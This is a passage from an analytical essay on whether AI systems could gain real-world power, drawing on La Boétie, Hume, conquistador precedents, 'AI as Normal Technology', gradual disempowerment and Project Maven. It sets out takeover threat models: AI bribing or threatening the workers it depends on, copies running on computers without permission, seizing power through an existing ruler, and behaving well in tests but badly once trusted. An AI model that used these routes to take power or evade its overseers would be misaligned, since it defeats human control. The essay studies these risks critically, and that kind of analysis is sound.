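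Engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs. Language models later learned to converse, write essays and code at about the same time, because they were trained on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on the remaining physical work all at once in the same way. They might, but the text for language models already existed, while robotics companies still have to collect most of their data. One Chinese firm, AgiBot, has built a 3,000-square-metre site that includes a mock convenience store, where people operate robots remotely to record how the work is done.

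Lee's best example is the chip industry. If everyone who works in it disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. The problem resembles the Polar Inuit's with the kayak, but on a much larger scale. The survivors would lack the workers' knowledge even though they owned the equipment and knew that chips were possible.

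Cotra replies, first, that companies may train AI systems on this knowledge, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than the factories can expand. Second, very capable systems could work out the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes. Lee isn't sure that the first reply works, because the routine jobs in a chip factory are probably automated already and the people who remain may be there to handle problems that nobody has written down. The second reply depends on whether the systems would have enough material and time to make those mistakes, and they wouldn't have long if the chips in their data centre were wearing out.

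AI systems might also manage without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades even for very clever systems. Nobody has much evidence either way, since the answer depends on how far thinking can replace experiment in a field that doesn't exist yet.

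### People with earpieces

The two are closer to agreeing on a weaker version of self-sufficiency, in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them what to do with their hands. They would use the system's expertise to do physical work that robots can't yet do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if the people were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

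Guiding people through physical work would also be harder than it sounds. In the biology trial, AI advice made no clear difference to the novices. Even a system that could watch people through a camera would have to explain in words how hard to push or when something feels loose.

They disagree most about how many people it would take. Cotra can imagine millions of robots needing only thousands of humans to do the remaining jobs. Lee thinks these scattered jobs would require many more people, at one point suggesting tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on the work of tens of millions of people, but nobody has calculated the number. She would like researchers to count the people along the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and track how the number changes.

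The number of people AI systems depend on matters because those people could refuse to work. If the systems depended on tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries, they would need the cooperation of whole societies, and a strike in one essential industry could shut them down. If they depended on only a thousand, they might get by with people who agreed with them or whom they had bribed or threatened.

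## Authority and institutions as sources of power

Human rulers also depend on people who could refuse to work for them. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, from about 1548, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would obey one man who is often weaker than most of them. A tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. La Boétie thought nobody needed to fight such a man. If people stopped supporting him, he would fall like a giant statue that had lost its pedestal.

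On this view, a ruler's power over millions depends very little on his own body. If people obeyed an AI system as they obey a king, its lack of a body might not matter much, though getting them to obey would be the hard part.

Refusing to obey a ruler is dangerous for anyone who does it alone, though La Boétie makes it sound easy. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 subjects and enough guards to punish 50 of them a day. Someone who refuses alone is certain to be punished, but if all 1,000 refuse together, each runs only a 5% risk that day. Each person's choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, and a ruler whom everybody hates can stay in power as long as the subjects can't coordinate.

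Two centuries later, David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, traced all government to "opinion", including what people presume others think. He considered three opinions essential: that the government benefits the public, that these particular rulers have a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Fear and the hope of reward are secondary because they work only for someone who already has authority. A tyrant can't frighten a whole country with his own physical strength. Hume allowed that a Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but the emperor still had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

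Hume thought that people's affection for a wise ruler can extend very far, but only if the ruler already holds a public position. Without one, the same wisdom has little influence outside a small circle. This is a problem for the argument that intelligence brings power, since a newcomer has no position and, as Hume noted, people are strongly attached to long-established governments. The newcomer would have to earn authority slowly or get it from someone who already has it.

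### Patel's automated firms

Patel, who came to reject defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, thinks power today comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and much less from brilliant scheming. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him a great deal of authority, not because of his brain alone.

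Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this. In Diplomacy, each player commands one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate with and often betray each other, so the game does test social skill. But no general can refuse a player's orders and no parliament can cut off the money, so the game leaves out the problem that La Boétie and Hume were writing about.

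He therefore thinks it more likely that automated firms will outcompete other firms "in normal capitalist ways" than that a single AI will outthink everyone else. Unlike a disembodied mind, a firm can own property, hold a bank account and sign contracts that courts will enforce. Its directors can put an AI system in charge of purchasing without asking the public, and suppliers will deliver whether a person or a program placed the order. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, could hire staff largely because a company backed it.

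A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a very capable AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies at once, all working towards the same goals, if there were enough computers. Such a group would be more like Trevithick's country than like Trevithick himself, because it could keep the benefits of its members' intelligence. However, the copies would need permission from whoever owned the computers, or a way to use the computers without it.

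The two pictures may also be harder to separate than Patel suggests. If copies of one model ran every department of a successful firm, we could accurately call the result either an automated firm or a single AI.

Firms can also gain political authority. The East India Company went to India to trade. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of its troops under Robert Clive defeated a Bengali army of about 50,000, mainly because Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, had secretly agreed with Clive to hold back his men. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which gave a business authority over millions of people. The British government could always change the company's charter, but it let the company rule much of India for about a century before taking over its territories in 1858.

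### Swedish earners, chief executives and politicians

Patel remarks that physicists are not running the world. Swedish records allow a more careful test of how far ability helps people rise. For decades, the army tested the reasoning of nearly all Swedish men at about 18 when assessing them for military service, and researchers have since linked the scores to the men's later careers.

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages and cognitive ability scores of about 59,000 men. Over most of the wage range, men with higher wages had higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than roughly 84% of the population. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

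Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied chief executives in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), using data on more than a million men. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of that score, his height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability and initiative. But more than a hundred times as many men in other management jobs had a better combination than he did.

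In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues studied all of Sweden's local politicians and members of parliament. On the Swedish army's intelligence test, which is scored from 1 to 9 with an average of 5, members of parliament scored about 6.4, local councillors about 5.7 and doctors about 7.4. Politicians also scored higher on average than their brothers, so they didn't owe their positions only to their families.

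These results fit Patel's view quite well. People with power are usually cleverer than average, but the very cleverest people mostly do something else. This doesn't show that ability beyond a certain level is useless. Suppose a country has 2 million men of working age and 500 top jobs that only the most able 5% can do. Then 100,000 men are qualified, and 199 out of every 200 of them will never get one of these jobs. Ambition, contacts and luck will decide who does, even though nobody could do the job without the ability. Many of the other qualified men may also prefer a different career, such as medicine.

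The test scores also leave out some of what we would call cognitive ability. An army test at 18 measures skills such as reasoning and spatial ability, but not how well someone will judge at 45 whether an ally is about to change sides. The psychologist's interview may pick up some of this, but researchers call the result "non-cognitive".

A bigger limitation for questions about AI is that all these men had human brains, so even the largest differences between them were fairly small. Most adults read at something like 200 to 300 words a minute. A study might well find that faster readers earn hardly any more than slower ones, but we couldn't use that to estimate how much a company would gain from a system that could read all of its contracts, letters and accounts in an afternoon. Likewise, we can't use a weak link between test scores and top positions among Swedes to judge what a mind far outside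 the human range could achieve, and anyone who expects such a mind to gain power needs other evidence.

### Small forces that took empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes defeat a vastly larger power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he had brought down the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European troops when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

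Kokotajlo accepts that the Europeans had better weapons but doesn't think this fully explains what happened. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. The warriors would have known the country much better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. The Europeans knew whom to approach, when they could break a promise, and how to talk their way out of situations they couldn't fight their way out of.

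If Kokotajlo is right, an AI system trying to take power would need an advantage over its opponents only about as large as the one Cortés had over his. It wouldn't need godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. By the end, the advisers might be the real rulers, and use the people who obeyed them to put down the people who didn't.

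The most obvious reply is that these forces were large once their local allies are counted. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army or less. Kokotajlo reports these numbers and counts the alliances as evidence of diplomatic skill. But the people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and could have said that they had used the foreigners to destroy an old enemy. Cortés needed skill to take advantage of this hostility, which existed before he arrived.

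Other critics put more weight on disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and many of the city's defenders. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro came, which set off a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had made an empire 90% weaker, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to one would still face odds of 1,000 to one. This calculation assumes that an army loses strength in proportion to its numbers, but it may lose far more if its commanders are dead and its remaining soldiers are sick or think the gods have turned against them.

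Kokotajlo points out that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and he had excellent ships and heavy guns for taking them. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

He may also underrate the weapons. Few people in the Americas had faced cavalry, and stone-edged swords were not much use against steel armour. The Inca later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, which suggests that the Spanish advantage came partly from surprise and shrank as people learned to counter it.

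Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors were not just lucky, because they had few failures compared with their successes, but some of those failures were large. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier come to Mexico to arrest Cortés and been defeated by him, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four made it back to Spanish territory. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for about three centuries.

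In both of these places, the Spanish had the same kinds of weapons as in Mexico and Peru but found no empire to take over. In Mexico and Peru, they had seized an emperor and given orders through him. For months, people who would never have taken orders from Pizarro brought him gold because their own ruler told them to. The Mapuche had no single ruler, so capturing one leader gave the Spanish no authority over the rest. Germs and local politics also differed from place to place, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it fits Hume's account, in which the quickest way to rule strangers is to control someone they already obey.

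The conquerors also had bodies, swords and ships from the start, and they claimed to speak for a powerful king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial for getting an audience with the emperors. Their success is good evidence that a small group can use other people's quarrels and institutions to gain far more power than it came with, but weaker evidence that skill alone would have been enough. To copy them, an AI system would have to find people who had a reason to want its help and could not simply switch it off afterwards.

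### Who decides what AI may do

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions can keep AI systems from getting this kind of power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like David Chapman, they attribute the growth of human power to technology and knowledge rather than biology. They say we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

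AI is part of that technology, so a more intelligent AI faces people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept chess as an exception, because a person working with an engine can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests, but they expect relatively few real-world tasks to be like this. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

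The persuasion trials don't contradict the second prediction, because participants were rarely asked to give up anything important. Mathematics, however, looks more like chess now than it did when the essay was written in 2025. In such fields, a person with an AI can do as well as the AI alone, but the AI makes most of the decisions. A chess player who copies every move from an engine will beat a grandmaster. He still has the authority, since he can leave the table or play a different move, but he can't tell which of the engine's moves to reject.

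Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument mainly on how organisations adopt technology. They expect that a system will have to work reliably in less important jobs long before anyone lets it make decisions with serious consequences. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory. Organisations can also limit a system to the access its job requires, audit its work, and install the software equivalent of a circuit breaker.

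Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where companies with better safety records have generally done better in business, and Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because regulators took away its licence. But they also discuss social media, where the same checks worked badly. Companies let recommendation algorithms choose what billions of people see without first showing that this was safe. The harm was hard to trace to any one product, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on the companies. AI advice on whom to hire or what to believe may be more like social media than like cars, because the harm from a bad decision is less visible than a car crash.

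A system could also behave well in every test and badly once it had enough authority. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to help detect it. This may work, but their argument then depends on how good those methods are, as well as on how cautious institutions are.

In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in laws and organisations, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change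 human life.

### Handing over authority step by step

An external limit on AI works only while the people who set it want to keep it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how institutions could give away their authority even if no AI system tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Another reason, which they consider easier to overlook, is that these systems can't run without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and most of these have to cooperate more or less willingly. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to give ordinary people education and political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and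 used machines for its work would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

La Boétie's subjects can bring down a tyrant by giving him nothing, because everything he has comes from them. This remedy would stop working if machines grew the food, collected the taxes and guarded the palace, since the tyrant might lose little when his subjects stopped serving him. Hume's emperor would no longer need to win over his guards either, though somebody would still have to control the machines.

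Countries that depend on oil provide a partial test, since their governments also get money without needing much work from most citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 states and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. A state can stop depending on its citizens' labour and still listen to them, but this may depend heavily on its institutions when the change begins.

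Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the handover. A company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 purchasing decisions a day, and it costs $10 to have someone check each one. If one decision in 100 is a mistake that costs $5,000, the mistakes cost $50,000 a day, so it is worth paying $10,000 to catch them. If the system improves until only one decision in 10,000 is a mistake, the expected loss falls to $500 a day. Checking then costs twenty times as much as it saves, so a sensible manager will stop checking every decision.

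This example helps show where the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor lies. They say that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, which is true of the system in its early form. But the incentive to supervise it disappears as it becomes more reliable. They partly accept this, saying that when a rule requires human approval of everything, people tend to approve without checking, or companies that follow the rule lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer auditing and monitoring. In the example, checking one decision in a hundred would cost only $100 a day and might reveal that the system had started to get worse, but it would be much less likely to catch a system that misbehaved only on the one day when it mattered.

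An institution may also find it hard to take back authority it has given away. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve loans for fifteen years. The bank would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but it might no longer employ anyone who knows how to approve loans. If all its competitors used similar systems, it couldn't hire such people from them either.

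People might not object, because they could be getting richer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans live well on investments or government payments while AI systems make more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford what they need. Political action could prevent this, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

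The argument has two weak points. First, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes, they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Second, it is often unclear who gains the power that ordinary people lose. The bank's owners may become more powerful, with the AI system as their tool. Kulveit and colleagues think that a good deal of power could pass to the systems themselves, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for the owners to supervise. Whether this counts as power depends on whether the systems have aims of their own. If they don't, people would lose control without any machine gaining it in the ordinary sense.

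For a mind that starts with no tools, body or resources, being given authority would be the easiest way to gain power. It would only have to be useful and wait, rather than win a war or deceive a guard.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it follows different rules. Military software already takes part in decisions about life and death. The American military began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The current system, made by the software company Palantir, combines information from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets.

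In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

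Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, Outlook India reported in September. The software reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Old intelligence could have led to the same mistake without any AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much the software contributed.

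The speed of the strikes doesn't settle this either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave a single officer little time to check each one. But twenty officers working around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each target, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war. We would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what information they could see, and how often they rejected one. If they approved nearly everything, the officers kept formal authority while the software made most of the choices in practice.

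Whatever happened at Minab, Maven contributed to physical effects on a very large scale without owning any aircraft. The military gave it data, a place in the chain of decisions and weapons at the end of that chain, so it didn't have to bargain or trick anyone. As far as anyone knows, it had no aims of its own, and its operators could have switched it off. It is therefore a good example of how much software can do through an institution, but not of an AI system gaining power for itself.

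Maven may also reduce the number of people a government needs to fight a war. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army unit using the system had about 20 people doing targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A leader who wanted to bomb someone for a bad reason would have far fewer officers to win over, but would still need mechanics, pilots and sailors, any of whom could refuse.
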